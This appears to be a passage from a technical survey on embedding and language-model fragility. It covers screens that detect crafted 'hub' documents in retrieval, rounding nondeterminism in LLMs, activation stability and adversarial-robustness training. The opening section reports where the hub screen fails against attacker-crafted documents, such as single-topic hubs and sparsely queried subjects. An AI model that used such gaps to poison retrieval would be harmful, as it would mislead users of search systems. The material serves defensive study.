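The screen caught every crafted hub in the main test, where the attacker could place a vector anywhere in the space. When the attacker had to produce actual text, the screen caught 91% on average over five runs and 79% in the worst run. It flagged only 1.1% of general overviews and definitions, which one might expect to resemble hubs.

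Natural hubs are harder to classify correctly. The screen flagged 86% of the documents that were already among the 1% most often retrieved, because popular documents and crafted hubs look the same by this measure. Pathak and Sharma suggest using a document's source to tell them apart.

They also tested whether a separate screen for each topic would catch hubs aimed at a single subject, but it caught no more than the global screen on any of five encoders. They attribute this to anisotropy, the same geometry that makes hubs powerful. If the average query on each topic points in nearly the same direction as the average over all topics, a document that moves towards one topic's queries also moves towards those on other topics, so the global screen detects it.

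Strong anisotropy didn't always help, however. The screen caught only 58% of single-topic hubs on E5, the most anisotropic of the five encoders, but all of them on gte-large, which was almost as anisotropic (0.95, compared with 0.96 for E5, on Pathak and Sharma's scale). Some other property must be responsible for the failures.

The screen can also miss hubs in an isolated subject with few sample queries. In the collection of COVID-19 research papers, which came with only 50 queries, a crafted document could dominate searches on its own subject while hardly appearing in others. A separate screen for that subject did even worse, because the genuine papers were so close together that many looked like hubs.

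## Rounding errors and noise inside language models

Rounding error can make two runs of the same model differ even when the input is the same, unlike typing errors and crafted documents, which change the input. Language models are especially sensitive to rounding error because each token they generate becomes part of the input for the next, so a single changed token can alter everything that follows.

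### Floating-point spacing

Computers store most numbers in floating point, which works like scientific notation with a fixed number of binary digits. The gap between neighbouring numbers therefore doubles at each power of two. In a format that stores $t$ digits after the leading 1, numbers between $2^k$ and $2^{k+1}$ are $2^{k-t}$ apart. Language models often run in bfloat16, a 16-bit format with $t = 7$, so numbers between 16 and 32 are $2^{4-7} = 0.125$ apart. In the same range, the spacing is about 0.000002 in float32 ($t = 23$) and $4 \times 10^{-15}$ in float64 ($t = 52$).

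Suppose a model's scores (logits) for two candidate tokens are 20.00 and 20.05. The next bfloat16 number above 20 is 20.125, and the midpoint between them is 20.0625, so both scores round to 20. The choice between the tokens then depends on an arbitrary rule, such as taking whichever comes first in the vocabulary. Rounding can also widen a gap. Scores of 20.06 and 20.07 become 20 and 20.125, so a difference of 0.01 grows to 0.125.

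The order of a sum matters because the computer rounds after each addition. Take $16 + 0.05 + 0.05$ in bfloat16. If the computer adds from left to right, it rounds $16.05$ to 16 both times, so the total is 16. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets about 0.1, and $16.1$ rounds to 16.125. Hardware usually keeps running totals in float32, which makes such discrepancies much smaller but doesn't remove them.

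*Stochastic CHAOS* (Joshi, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2026) explains why the order of addition varies. A graphics processor splits a long sum among many parallel threads, and the way it combines their results can depend on how many requests it is processing together. A user who sends the same prompt twice may get different answers because the number of other people's requests has changed.

Rounding errors usually don't change which token scores highest, so the text stays the same. But it might change when two scores are nearly tied. Joshi and colleagues imagine a model completing "The recipe calls for sugar, flour, and" with a probability of 0.500 for "eggs" and 0.499 for "butter". The gap between the scores is $\ln(0.500/0.499) = 0.002$. For scores between 16 and 32, that is about a thousand float32 steps but only a sixtieth of a bfloat16 step.

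### How errors grow through the layers

Each layer of a transformer adds its output to a running vector for each token, called the residual stream. An error in an early layer therefore passes through all the later ones. Baek (2026), in *Numerical Fragility in Transformers*, derives a bound on the total. Let $X$ be the exact activations after the last of $N$ layers, $\tilde X$ the computed ones, and $u$ the largest relative error of a single rounding. To a first approximation,

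$$\frac{\|\tilde X - X\|}{\|X\|} \le u \sum_{\ell=1}^{N} \frac{M_\ell}{\|X\|} \prod_{k=\ell+1}^{N} (1 + \rho_k).$$

$M_\ell$ measures how much rounding error layer $\ell$ creates, and $\rho_k$ is the spectral norm of the Jacobian of what layer $k$ adds to the residual stream. If every $\rho_k$ is 0.5 in a 12-layer model, the bound allows an error from the first layer to grow by a factor of $1.5^{11}$, or about 86, while an error from the last layer doesn't grow. The actual growth can be much smaller because the bound multiplies the worst cases of each layer.

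Part of $M_\ell$ comes from layer normalisation, which subtracts the mean of a vector's entries and divides by their spread. For a vector $x$ whose entries have variance $\sigma^2$, this part is proportional to

$$\|x\|_2\,\frac{c + 2\sigma^2}{(\sigma^2 + c)^{3/2}},$$

where $c$ is a small constant that prevents division by zero. If $c$ is negligible, the expression is about $2\|x\|_2/\sigma$. It is largest when the entries are big but almost equal, because subtracting the mean then cancels their leading digits and leaves mostly rounding error.

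Baek tested a practical version of the formula on GPT-2 by comparing low-precision runs with float32. The predicted error correlated positively with the measured error in all 18 runs, and omitting the growth through later layers made the prediction worse in 17 of them. The formula was only moderately good at ranking layers by their contribution, with an average rank correlation of 0.36. Compared with increasing $c$ in randomly chosen layers, increasing it in layers selected with the formula gave nearly the same final error but reduced the worst error by more than half.

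*Chaos in reason* (Jaca, Török and Benedek, 2026) measured the Jacobians of a language model's components separately. Attention and the feed-forward blocks expanded perturbations, while normalisation and the residual connections counteracted the expansion. When small random vectors were added to a prompt's embeddings, the model's internal states during text generation diverged from those of the unperturbed run in occasional jumps. We would expect a jump when a perturbation changes which token is chosen, because the next input vector is then completely different.

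### Three regimes

Islam and colleagues, whose condition numbers for Llama-3.1-8B appeared at the start, examined what happens as a perturbation shrinks toward the limits of floating point. They added $\epsilon v$ to an input embedding, where $v$ is a vector of length 1, and recorded the model's last hidden vector. They describe three regimes:

- In the constant regime, $\epsilon$ is so small that rounding removes the perturbation, and the output stays the same to the last bit.
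- In the chaotic regime, the perturbation survives rounding and sets off different rounding errors in later layers, which dominate the change in the output.
- In the signal-dominated regime, the perturbation is large enough for the output to change roughly as the Jacobian predicts.

The team ran the prompt "The capital of France is" through Llama-3.1-8B in float32. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, perturbations in sensitive directions grew more than those in insensitive ones. With $\epsilon = 10^{-10}$, all directions, including a random one, behaved much alike. The transitions between regimes occurred at larger perturbations in bfloat16 and at smaller ones in float64.

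The output stayed constant up to an $\epsilon$ of about $9 \times 10^{-11}$ on average over all 4,096 principal directions, even though their condition numbers ranged from 615 to almost zero. A likely reason is that the threshold depends on the smallest entries of the embedding, because the output can respond as soon as any entry changes, however sensitive the model is in that direction. If $v$ is spread evenly over 4,096 entries, each entry shifts by $\epsilon/64$ before rounding. An entry of 0.01 has float32 neighbours $9 \times 10^{-10}$ away, so its rounded value changes only once $\epsilon$ reaches about $3 \times 10^{-8}$. An entry of 0.00001 has neighbours $9 \times 10^{-13}$ away and changes at about $3 \times 10^{-11}$.

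Islam and colleagues also increased $\epsilon$ in many tiny steps and divided the change in the output at each step by the step size, a ratio they call the instability. They used prompts from TruthfulQA, which contains general-knowledge questions, and AdvBench, which contains harmful requests. They tested Llama-3.1-8B on 100 prompts per dataset and GPT-OSS-20B on 10.

| Model and prompts | Median instability | Mean instability | Largest shift of the output | Mean margin | Smallest margin |
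|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, AdvBench | 0 | 676,000 | 0.0003 | 0.6196 | 0.6196 |
| GPT-OSS-20B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 263,000 | 0.0003 | 0.9767 | 0.9767 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, AdvBench | 0 | 3,780,000 | 0.0001 | 0.6175 | 0.6175 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, TruthfulQA | 0 | 8,840,000 | 0.0146 | 0.5351 | 0.5035 |

The median is zero because most steps left the output unchanged. The means are very large because the other steps produced small jumps, and the calculation divides each jump by a far smaller step size. Suppose $\epsilon$ increases in 1,000 steps of $10^{-13}$, and the output jumps by $10^{-5}$ at ten of them. Each jump has an instability of $10^{-5}/10^{-13} = 10^8$, so the mean over all 1,000 steps is a million, even though the output has moved by at most 0.0001. With equal steps, the mean is the total distance the output travels divided by the length of the sweep.

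The margin, which is the gap between the top two tokens, shows the practical effect better. In three of the four rows, the smallest margin during the sweep equals the mean to four decimal places, so the margin barely changed. In the fourth, the minimum is 0.03 below the mean, which is far too little to close a gap of 0.5.

To test tiny margins, the team adjusted the embedding until the top two scores were almost equal. They then varied it along two directions at once, in steps of $10^{-10}$ up to $10^{-8}$ either way, and recorded the winning token at each grid point. Between 15.4% and 16.3% of neighbouring pairs of cells had different winners, depending on the two directions used, and the grid contained roughly 800 separate regions. If an independent coin toss decided each cell, the figure would be 50%, so the pattern isn't pure noise.

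A step of $10^{-8}$ in the most sensitive direction should move the last hidden vector by only $615 \times 10^{-8}$, or about 0.000006, which is a few times the spacing between float32 numbers near 20. Rounding error can therefore determine which token scores highest throughout the grid, but only because the top tokens were almost exactly tied at the starting point. With the original prompt, one token has a clear lead.

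Another test suggests that the underlying function is much smoother than its computed values. A single estimate of the largest condition number was above 900, although the true value is 615. Averaging ten runs with a little added noise gave about 600. Islam and colleagues also suggest that rounding explains the failure rates of 23% to 31% that other researchers found in systems of several cooperating language models, but they didn't test this.

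### Chaotic and repeating feedback loops

Whether a rounding difference matters in the long run depends on what the model does with it at later steps. Jones (2026), in *Chaos and bifurcations in continuous language-model feedback*, studied this with a loop that never settles on a single token. The model reads a fixed prompt and one further embedding $x$, and assigns each token $t$ a probability $p_t$. The next input is the average of all the token embeddings $e_t$, weighted by those probabilities:

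$$F(x) = \sum_t p_t(x)\, e_t.$$

If the model uses one table for both input and output tokens, the derivative of this map is

$$\frac{1}{T}\,\Sigma_p\, J(x),$$

where $J$ is the Jacobian of the last hidden vector, $\Sigma_p$ is the covariance of the token embeddings under the probabilities $p$, and $T$ is the temperature, a setting that spreads the probabilities more evenly when it is higher. With just two candidate tokens whose embeddings are a distance $D$ apart, $\Sigma_p$ has a norm of $p(1-p)D^2$, so the same shift in the hidden vector moves the next input about 25 times as far at a tie as when one token has a probability of 99%.

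The loop either repeated a short text forever or never repeated itself, depending on the temperature and on a fixed vector that Jones added inside the network to steer it. He called the non-repeating loops chaotic if tiny differences also grew on average. A difference that starts at $d$ and grows by a factor of $e^\lambda$ per step reaches 1% after about $\ln(0.01/d)/\lambda$ steps, which is about 100 steps for $d = 10^{-15}$ and $\lambda = 0.3$.

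Jones ran each loop twice in float64 from the same starting point, changing only how many other loops the processor ran alongside it. The table shows how many pairs of runs drifted more than 1% apart.

| Model | Chaotic loops that separated | Repeating loops that separated |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 190 of 192 | 10 of 192 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 |
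| Llama-3.3-70B | 24 of 24 | 0 of 24 |

In 182 of the 192 repeating loops in the smallest model, the two runs stayed together for all 1,500 steps. When Jones kept the shapes of the matrices the same in both runs, every pair was identical to the last bit, so the order of the sums must have caused the separation. In bfloat16, almost every pair separated within one or two steps, including those in repeating loops, because the rounding differences are so much larger that stable feedback no longer keeps the runs together.

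Ordinary training never gives a model a weighted average of many token embeddings as input. Chaotic and repeating loops both use such inputs, so the absence of these inputs from training can't by itself explain why only the chaotic loops amplify rounding errors.

Unlike this loop, ordinary text generation commits to one token at a time and the context grows, so Jones also tested actual answers. Using a reasoning method that feeds back averaged embeddings, the smallest Qwen model answered 23 of 96 additions correctly, and running other additions alongside changed 56% of its answers. At a higher temperature, it answered 90 correctly and the 7-billion-parameter model answered all 96, and neither model's answers changed. With ordinary decoding that always takes the top token, the larger model solved 89% of a set of school mathematics problems, and using a different batch size changed 2.3% of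 its answers.

Three models trained for reasoning were less consistent, with 10% to 29% of answers changing. Nearly all the changes were on problems where the model hit its token limit in at least one of the two runs. Among problems the model finished in both runs, 3 of 480 answers changed with averaged embeddings and none of 477 changed with ordinary sampling.

### Near-ties or missing data

None of these studies relates numerical instability to data density. They varied the precision, the direction of the perturbation, the temperature and the batch, but they didn't measure how much training text resembled a prompt or how many training activations lay near a given activation.

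Near-ties between tokens are a better-supported explanation than sparse training data for rounding errors that change the output. The frequent flips in Llama occurred at a constructed tie, while ordinary margins barely changed. In the feedback loops, steering produced chaos mainly by making more tokens compete, at least in the smallest model. Sparse training data could still contribute indirectly. A model that has seen few relevant examples may give several tokens similar scores, and Baek's bound would be larger if poor coverage made some layers steeper. Separating the two effects would require comparing well-covered and poorly covered prompts with equal margins. Token counts like those used to find under-trained tokens would be a good starting point for measuring coverage.

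Noise that someone adds deliberately gives a different kind of information from a near-tie, because it also measures how quickly the gap responds. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, use it to find doubtful steps in a model's reasoning. They add Gaussian noise to the embeddings of the question and the response, then recompute the probability of every token that the model wrote. After several repetitions, each token's score is the variance of its log-probability:

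$$\text{score}(x_t) = \operatorname{Var}_{\delta}\left[\log P(x_t \mid \text{earlier embeddings} + \delta)\right].$$

In one example, Llama had to track football players as they swapped positions, and it wrongly placed one at "left" midfielder instead of "right". The table shows the probabilities of "left" and of a harmless word choice in the next sentence, each with its most likely alternative.

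| Choice | Probabilities without noise | Probabilities with noise | Score gap without noise | Score gap with noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "At" or "After" | 0.252 and 0.222 | 0.248 and 0.219 | 0.13 | 0.12 |
| "left" or "right" | 0.773 and 0.222 | 0.696 and 0.295 | 1.25 | 0.86 |

The choice at "At" is much closer to a tie than the one at "left", but noise hardly moved the gap, and either candidate word would lead to the same answer. The gap at "left" is ten times as wide, but noise shrank it by almost a third. In terms of the safe radius $m/L$, "At" has a small margin $m$ and "left" has a large sensitivity $L$. A score based only on the probabilities would have wrongly picked out "At".

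Wen and colleagues compared their scores with nine existing ones on 300 responses that contained errors, using three models on mathematics and logic problems. They also tested an adversarial version, which replaces the random noise with one step in the direction that most reduces the probability of the whole response. When each method could flag 10% of a response, the adversarial version found the error in 34% to 45% of cases, depending on the model and the type of problem. Random noise found 28% to 40%, and the best existing method in each setting found 25% to 31%. The margin of error is about 6 percentage points, so the advantage of random noise over existing methods is uncertain in several settings. The method can find places where the model's reasoning is fragile, but it doesn't show whether training data was scarce there.

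### Stable regions between activations

Much larger perturbations can have surprisingly little effect. Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, took two prompts and recorded their activations $A$ and $B$ at the last token, after the first layer. They then replaced $A$ with points on the straight line between the two,

$$A + \alpha(B - A), \qquad 0 \le \alpha \le 1,$$

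and ran the remaining layers. For each of 50 values of $\alpha$, they measured how far the final activation had moved from its original position, as a fraction of the distance at $\alpha = 1$.

For dissimilar prompts, the output hardly changed at first, then jumped near the middle of the line and levelled off again. Janiak and colleagues conclude that activations lie in stable regions with sharp boundaries. Other researchers call these regions activation plateaus. For three pairs of similar prompts, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", the output of a small Qwen2 model changed almost in proportion to $\alpha$, and the team infers that the activations in each pair shared a region.

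These regions are much larger than the linear pieces of a ReLU network. The line between two dissimilar prompts seemed to cross only one region boundary, while hundreds or thousands of the network's internal gates switched sign along it.

The team repeated the measurement on 1,000 pairs of unrelated book passages, using models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. In models with random weights, the curve was almost straight. It became more step-like during training, and larger models had sharper steps. Because the steepness grew during training, it can't be left over from the initial weights, unlike the steepness in the two-layer networks of Melamed and colleagues. Training seems to flatten the curve near real activations and concentrate the change in the gaps between them. But the curves show relative distance, so a sharper step doesn't necessarily mean a larger change in the output.

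Stable regions are consistent with the rounding experiments because those experiments involve far smaller perturbations. Two activations in GPT-2 are typically about 40 apart, whereas storing one in float32 shifts it by a few millionths. Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, also found that the output changed steadily but slowly inside a region before the jump.

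### Resistance depends on direction

A model could be robust because later layers correct small errors in its activations. This would be useful under superposition, because overlapping features interfere with each other. The correction would have to suppress random mixtures of features while letting a change in a single feature through.

Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, tested this in six models. They rotated an activation toward a chosen direction while keeping its length fixed, and recorded the angle at which a later layer's response crossed a threshold. For two directions with critical angles $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$, they also rotated toward mixtures of the two. If $\varphi$ sets the proportions of the mixture and $\alpha$ is its critical angle, they fitted the exponent $p$ in

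$$\left(\frac{\sin\alpha\cos\varphi}{\sin\alpha_1}\right)^p + \left(\frac{\sin\alpha\sin\varphi}{\sin\alpha_2}\right)^p = 1.$$

When $p = 2$, mixtures are no harder to detect than pure directions, after allowing for how sensitive the model is to each. When $p$ is larger, a mixture needs a stronger push to be detected. If the model is equally sensitive to two directions, an equal mixture of them needs a push $2^{1/2 - 1/p}$ times as large as either direction alone. The last column of the table gives the extra push this formula implies for the median $p$ in Gemma-2-9B.

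| Type of direction | Median $p$ | Mean $p$ (95% interval) | Extra push for an equal mixture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contrast between matched prompts, such as "he" and "she" | 2.30 | 2.42 (2.29–2.62) | 4.6% |
| Features from a sparse autoencoder | 2.19 | 2.28 (2.14–2.47) | 3.1% |
| Directions optimised for a strong response | 2.16 | 2.21 (2.01–2.42) | 2.6% |
| Main directions of variation | 1.97 | 2.03 (1.94–2.12) | about 0 |
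| Differences between unrelated prompts | 2.02 | 2.05 (2.00–2.10) | about 0 |
| Random | 2.02 | 2.03 (2.00–2.07) | about 0 |

The pattern is consistent but the effect is small. The result for matched prompts held in all six models. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim argue that the effect would be larger if they knew the model's true features. In a toy network with known features, $p$ was between 3 and 3.4, and it fell to between 2.3 and 2.6 when they tilted the directions so that their cosine similarity with the true ones was about 0.8. The raw differences in sensitivity between directions are much larger. By one measure of the change in the model's predictions, the most sensitive direction had about 70 times the effect of the least sensitive.

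Another interpretation they offer is that, if activations lie near a low-dimensional surface, later layers may return slightly displaced ones to it. Small steps off that surface would then affect the model least, even though there is no data there.

### Activations that no text produces

Giglemiani and colleagues compared real and artificial activations in the smallest GPT-2 model to find out whether only the real ones are stable. They drew some artificial activations from a normal distribution with the same mean and covariance as real activations. They built others by adding up a few features from a sparse autoencoder. In one version, they replaced each feature with another that was active about equally often. In the other, they also matched the angles between the features.

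The team moved each starting point toward a random activation until the output after the last layer had shifted by a fixed amount, and repeated this 1,000 times for each type. Real activations generally had to move the farthest to produce that shift. Those built from features without matching the angles had to move the least, and the other two types were in between.

This is fairly good evidence that the model is more sensitive at activations that real data never produces. The random points have the same mean and covariance as real activations, so their overall position and spread can't explain the difference. Margins can't explain it either, because the team measured how far activations moved, not whether the chosen token changed. But the experiment covers only one layer of one small model. The fixed threshold could also be misleading if artificial activations produce larger responses overall.

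The team also moved real activations toward either another real activation or a random one. The output changed most sharply after an average distance of 20.6 when moving toward a real activation and 26.2 when moving toward a random one. Moving from real data into empty space therefore disturbed the model less than moving toward other real data, even though a point already in empty space was more fragile.

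These experiments compare real activations with artificial ones, so they don't show whether rare real activations are more fragile than common ones. Researchers could test this with the same method by grouping real activations according to the distance to their nearest neighbours and comparing how far activations in each group can move before the output jumps.

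## Training methods that reduce the fragility

Training can make an encoder less fragile by adding training points, by limiting how sharply the encoder's output changes with its input, or by rearranging the embeddings. Most methods act only at the training inputs and a short distance around them, so they cover little of the input space where examples are scarce. Limits on the weights are the main exception, because they constrain the encoder at every input.

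### The adversarial training objective

Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, write the goal of adversarial training as

$$\min_u\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\sup_{\tilde x\in B(x,\varepsilon)} \ell\big(u(\tilde x),\,y\big)\right].$$

The loss $\ell$ measures how wrong the classifier $u$ is when the true label is $y$. $B(x,\varepsilon)$ is the set of inputs within distance $\varepsilon$ of $x$, and the supremum is the largest loss in that set. The expectation averages this worst loss over the data, and the outer minimum selects the classifier with the lowest average.

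Finding the exact worst input takes too much computation, so training programs approximate it with a few gradient steps. With ten steps, each weight update takes about eleven forward and backward passes instead of one.

Adversarial training extends coverage from individual training examples to small balls of radius $\varepsilon$ around them. Inputs outside these balls don't enter the objective, and regions where training data is sparse contain few balls. This is consistent with Wu and colleagues' finding that models remained less accurate on rare classes than on common ones after adversarial training.

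### Unlabelled data

A variant of the objective called TRADES makes it possible to add examples without labels. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019), in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*, write it as

$$\ell(x,y) + \beta \max_{x'\in B(x,\varepsilon)} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(p(\cdot\,|\,x)\,\|\,p(\cdot\,|\,x')\big).$$

The first term is the ordinary loss on the unaltered input. In the second, $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how much the predicted probabilities change when the input moves from $x$ to $x'$, and $\beta$ sets the weight of this term. The second term contains no label because measuring this change doesn't require knowing the right answer.

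A simple model shows why robustness takes more data than ordinary accuracy. Suppose the examples of two classes scatter around the points $(1,\dots,1)$ and $(-1,\dots,-1)$ in $d$ dimensions. A linear classifier learns its weights by reversing the sign of the training examples in the second class, then averaging all the training examples. Each weight is then 1 plus a random error, which shrinks as the number of examples grows.

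These errors mostly cancel when the classifier scores an unaltered input. An attacker who shifts every input value by $\varepsilon$ against the sign of its weight lowers the score by $\varepsilon\sum_j |w_j|$, where the errors add up.

Under the scaling that Carmon and colleagues use, with 10,000 times as many dimensions as examples, the errors in the weights have a standard deviation of 10, and the classifier gets about 16% of unaltered inputs wrong. An attacker with $\varepsilon = 0.25$ raises this to about 84%. With 25 times as many examples, the standard deviation falls to 2 and the error rate under attack falls to about 0.7%.

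Carmon and colleagues prove that the additional examples don't need labels, because the classifier trained on the small labelled set can label them. If it mislabels 16% of them, the average keeps about two-thirds of the signal, and the random error in that average shrinks almost as it would with true labels.

The extra examples help by determining the weights more accurately in every direction, which is an improvement in training coverage. They are still far too few to make the data dense in so many dimensions. Extra examples had the same effect in the sphere experiments of Gilmer and colleagues.

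To test this on photographs, the team added 500,000 unlabelled images to the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10. They labelled the new images with an ordinary classifier and then trained a second network with TRADES on the whole set. Accuracy under their strongest attack, with perturbations limited to 8/255, was 62.5%, compared with 55.4% for TRADES on the original images alone. Accuracy on unaltered images rose from 84.9% to 89.7%.

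Ordinary training on the same enlarged set gave 96.4% accuracy on unaltered images and 0% under attack. Using eleven times as many images made the data much denser but provided no robustness until training also covered the space immediately around each image.

Replacing the classifier's labels with the true ones raised accuracy by at most 1 percentage point on SVHN, a collection of photographed house numbers. *Are Labels Required for Improving Adversarial Robustness?* (2019) similarly found that unlabelled images gave over 95% of the improvement from the same number of labelled images.

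The relevance of the images matters more. In Carmon and colleagues' model, if only half of the unlabelled examples belong to either class, learning takes twice as many relevant examples and therefore four times as many in total. To extend CIFAR-10, they used a classifier to pick images that resembled those already in it. This keeps irrelevant images out, but it probably also favours the kinds of image that CIFAR-10 already covers well.

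### Generated images

A diffusion model learns to turn random noise into images like those in its training set, so it can make new images where no suitable photographs exist. In *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training*, Wang, Pang and colleagues (2023) raised robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 66.1% to 70.7% by replacing images from an older diffusion model with images from a newer one. They note that people can't see a difference between the two models' images.

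| Network | Generated images | Passes through the data (epochs) | Accuracy on unaltered images | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller | 1 million | 400 | 91.1% | 63.4% |
| Smaller | 50 million | 1,600 | 92.3% | 67.2% |
| Smaller | 20 million | 2,400 | 92.4% | 67.3% |
| Larger | 1 million | 400 | 92.0% | 65.5% |
| Larger | 5 million | 800 | 92.6% | 67.9% |
| Larger | 50 million | 2,000 | 93.3% | 70.7% |

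Training time rose along with the number of images, so the table doesn't separate their effects. The smaller network did slightly better with 20 million images and longer training than with 50 million and shorter training.

The CIFAR-10 generator learned from the same 50,000 photographs as the classifier, so it can produce images that fall between them but has no other source of information about animals or vehicles they don't show. Results on TinyImageNet, a set of small photographs in 200 classes, suggest that this limit matters. A million images from a generator trained on TinyImageNet gave a robust accuracy of 23.4%, not far above the 21.6% of an earlier network trained without generated images. A million images of the same classes from a generator trained on the much larger ImageNet gave 31.3%.

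If generated images mainly filled sparse regions of the data, we might expect them to help most where real images are scarcest, as in CIFAR-100, which has a tenth as many photographs per class as CIFAR-10. The table compares Wang and colleagues' best networks with earlier ones of the same architecture that used no generated images. The last column shows accuracy under attack divided by ordinary accuracy.

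| Dataset | Real images per class | Generated images | Unaltered | Under attack | Share of correct images that survived |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | None | 85.3% | 57.1% | 67% |
| CIFAR-10 | 5,000 | 50 million | 93.3% | 70.7% | 76% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | None | 60.9% | 30.0% | 49% |
| CIFAR-100 | 500 | 50 million | 75.2% | 42.7% | 57% |

The share that survived rose by 9 points on CIFAR-10 and 7 on CIFAR-100, so the scarcer dataset didn't benefit more. The comparison is rough, because the newer networks also trained for ten times as many epochs and CIFAR-100's generator had fewer examples of each class to learn from. For the runs with a million generated images, the team made five million and kept, for each class, the 20% that an ordinary classifier scored highest. This filtering removes bad images but probably also unusual ones, so it may have worked against rare images.

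On 2 April 2026, the best robust accuracy on RobustBench for CIFAR-10, with perturbations of up to 8/255, was 73.71%. The network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (2024), learned from 300 million synthetic images and classified 93.68% of unaltered images correctly. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. It is larger than Wang and colleagues' best network and learned from six times as many images, which raised robust accuracy by 3 points. Wang and colleagues still lead RobustBench on CIFAR-100, at 42.66%.

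Diffusion models may also help through their internal representations. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (2026) found that training a classifier to align its internal representations with those of a diffusion model further improved robustness.

### Penalties on steepness

A penalty can limit the encoder's slope without searching for attacks. The simplest adds the squared Frobenius norm of the Jacobian, $\|J(x)\|_F^2$, to the loss at each training input. Computing the whole Jacobian takes one backward pass per output. Computing $J^\top v$ for a random unit vector $v$ in the output space takes a single pass and is enough to estimate the norm, because the average of $\|J^\top v\|_2^2$ over all such vectors is $\|J\|_F^2$ divided by the number of outputs. Khan, Gehring and Paaßen (2026), in *Robust Deep Prototype Classifiers via Lipschitz Training*, credit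 this use of random projections to Hoffman, Roberts and Yaida.

Their own penalty needs only one extra forward pass. For each training input $x_i$, it draws a neighbour $y_i$ by adding Gaussian noise with standard deviation $\sigma$, and then adds up

$$\sum_i \Big[\,\|g(x_i)-g(y_i)\|_2^2 - L^2\,\|x_i-y_i\|_2^2\,\Big]_+ .$$

The first term in the brackets is the squared distance between the two embeddings, and the second is the largest value possible for an encoder with Lipschitz constant $L$. The symbol $[\cdot]_+$ replaces negative values with zero, so pairs within the limit add nothing to the loss. The total loss is the classification loss plus $\lambda$ times this sum. The table shows the results as Khan and colleagues raised $\lambda$ with $L$ fixed at 0.032.

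| Dataset | $\lambda$ | Sampled pairs over the limit | Average stretch | Accuracy on unaltered images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1 | 87% | 0.049 | 98.5% |
| MNIST | 10 | 25% | 0.028 | 98.3% |
| MNIST | 100 | 4% | 0.021 | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 1 | 100% | 0.200 | 78.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 95% | 0.081 | 75.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 100 | 40% | 0.034 | 67.0% |
| Imagenette | 1 | 98% | 0.103 | 76.4% |
| Imagenette | 10 | 55% | 0.041 | 66.5% |
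| Imagenette | 100 | 13% | 0.023 | 30.7% |

The encoders never met the limit completely, and on the colour photographs a stricter penalty cost a lot of accuracy.

Even when the average stretch is below the limit, the stretch in the worst direction is too large, because random noise almost never points that way. For an encoder with $d$ inputs, $k$ outputs and Jacobian $J$, the typical stretch in a random direction is $\|J\|_F/\sqrt d$. At most $k$ independent directions affect the output, so the largest stretch is at least $\|J\|_F/\sqrt k$, which is $\sqrt{d/k}$ times the typical one.

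The MNIST encoder has 784 inputs and 16 outputs, so this factor is 7. With $\lambda = 10$, the encoder's average stretch of 0.028 is under the limit. But if the encoder is roughly linear over the length of the noise, its worst stretch must be at least about 0.2, six times the limit. Adversarial training doesn't have this weakness because it searches for the worst direction.

Both penalties apply only at or near the training inputs. Khan and colleagues warn that if $\sigma$ is too small, the encoder can satisfy the limit close to the data and remain unconstrained farther away. A larger $\sigma$ covers more space but weakens the constraint. The allowed distance keeps growing with the noise, while the embedding's actual movement levels off, so distant pairs rarely exceed the limit.

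### Limits on the weights

Spectral normalisation constrains the encoder everywhere, including where there is no data. It divides each weight matrix $W$ by its spectral norm, the largest factor by which $W$ can stretch a vector. Each layer then has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, and because ReLU doesn't stretch distances either, so does a chain of these layers. A related penalty adds the squared spectral norms to the loss, which discourages large values without forbidding them.

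The linear model with 10,000 untrained weights shows how this can help in directions without data. A model with one output has a single row of weights $w$, whose spectral norm is its length, so the normalised output at the training point $(1,0,\dots,0)$ is $w_1/\|w\|_2$. Its derivative with respect to any other weight is

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial w_j}\,\frac{w_1}{\|w\|_2} = -\frac{w_1 w_j}{\|w\|_2^3}.$$

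Without normalisation this derivative was zero, so the untrained weights kept their random values. Now each of them reduces the output, so training can increase the margin by shrinking them. Once they reach zero, the output is 1 and the boundary is 1 away, ten times as far as before.

Normalisation alone would not have done this, because rescaling the original weights leaves the safe radius unchanged until training moves them.

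Limiting the spectral norm has less effect when a layer has many outputs. The norm measures only the largest stretch, so a weight matrix can, without raising the norm, keep random values in a direction where the training data barely varies, provided it stretches some other direction more. The limit then bounds the encoder's sensitivity in that direction but doesn't necessarily remove it. Deep networks also usually stretch distances much less than the layer-by-layer limits allow, which can make the margins small as well.

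### Adversarial training of encoders

An encoder trained without class labels can still undergo adversarial training if its objective compares embeddings. Let $g_0$ be a frozen copy of the original encoder. We can then train a new encoder $g$ with

$$\min_g\ \mathbb{E}_x\left[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}\ \|g(x+\delta)-g_0(x)\|_2^2\right].$$

Training finds the perturbation that moves the encoder's embedding farthest from the one a frozen copy of the original encoder gives the unaltered input, then updates the encoder to reduce that distance. Comparing against the frozen copy prevents the encoder from achieving stability by mapping every input to the same vector.

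If the remaining distance is at most $\eta$ for every perturbation, any two inputs in the ball have embeddings at most $2\eta$ apart. The unaltered input's embedding has also moved by at most $\eta$, so classifiers and search systems built for the old encoder should still work if $\eta$ is small.

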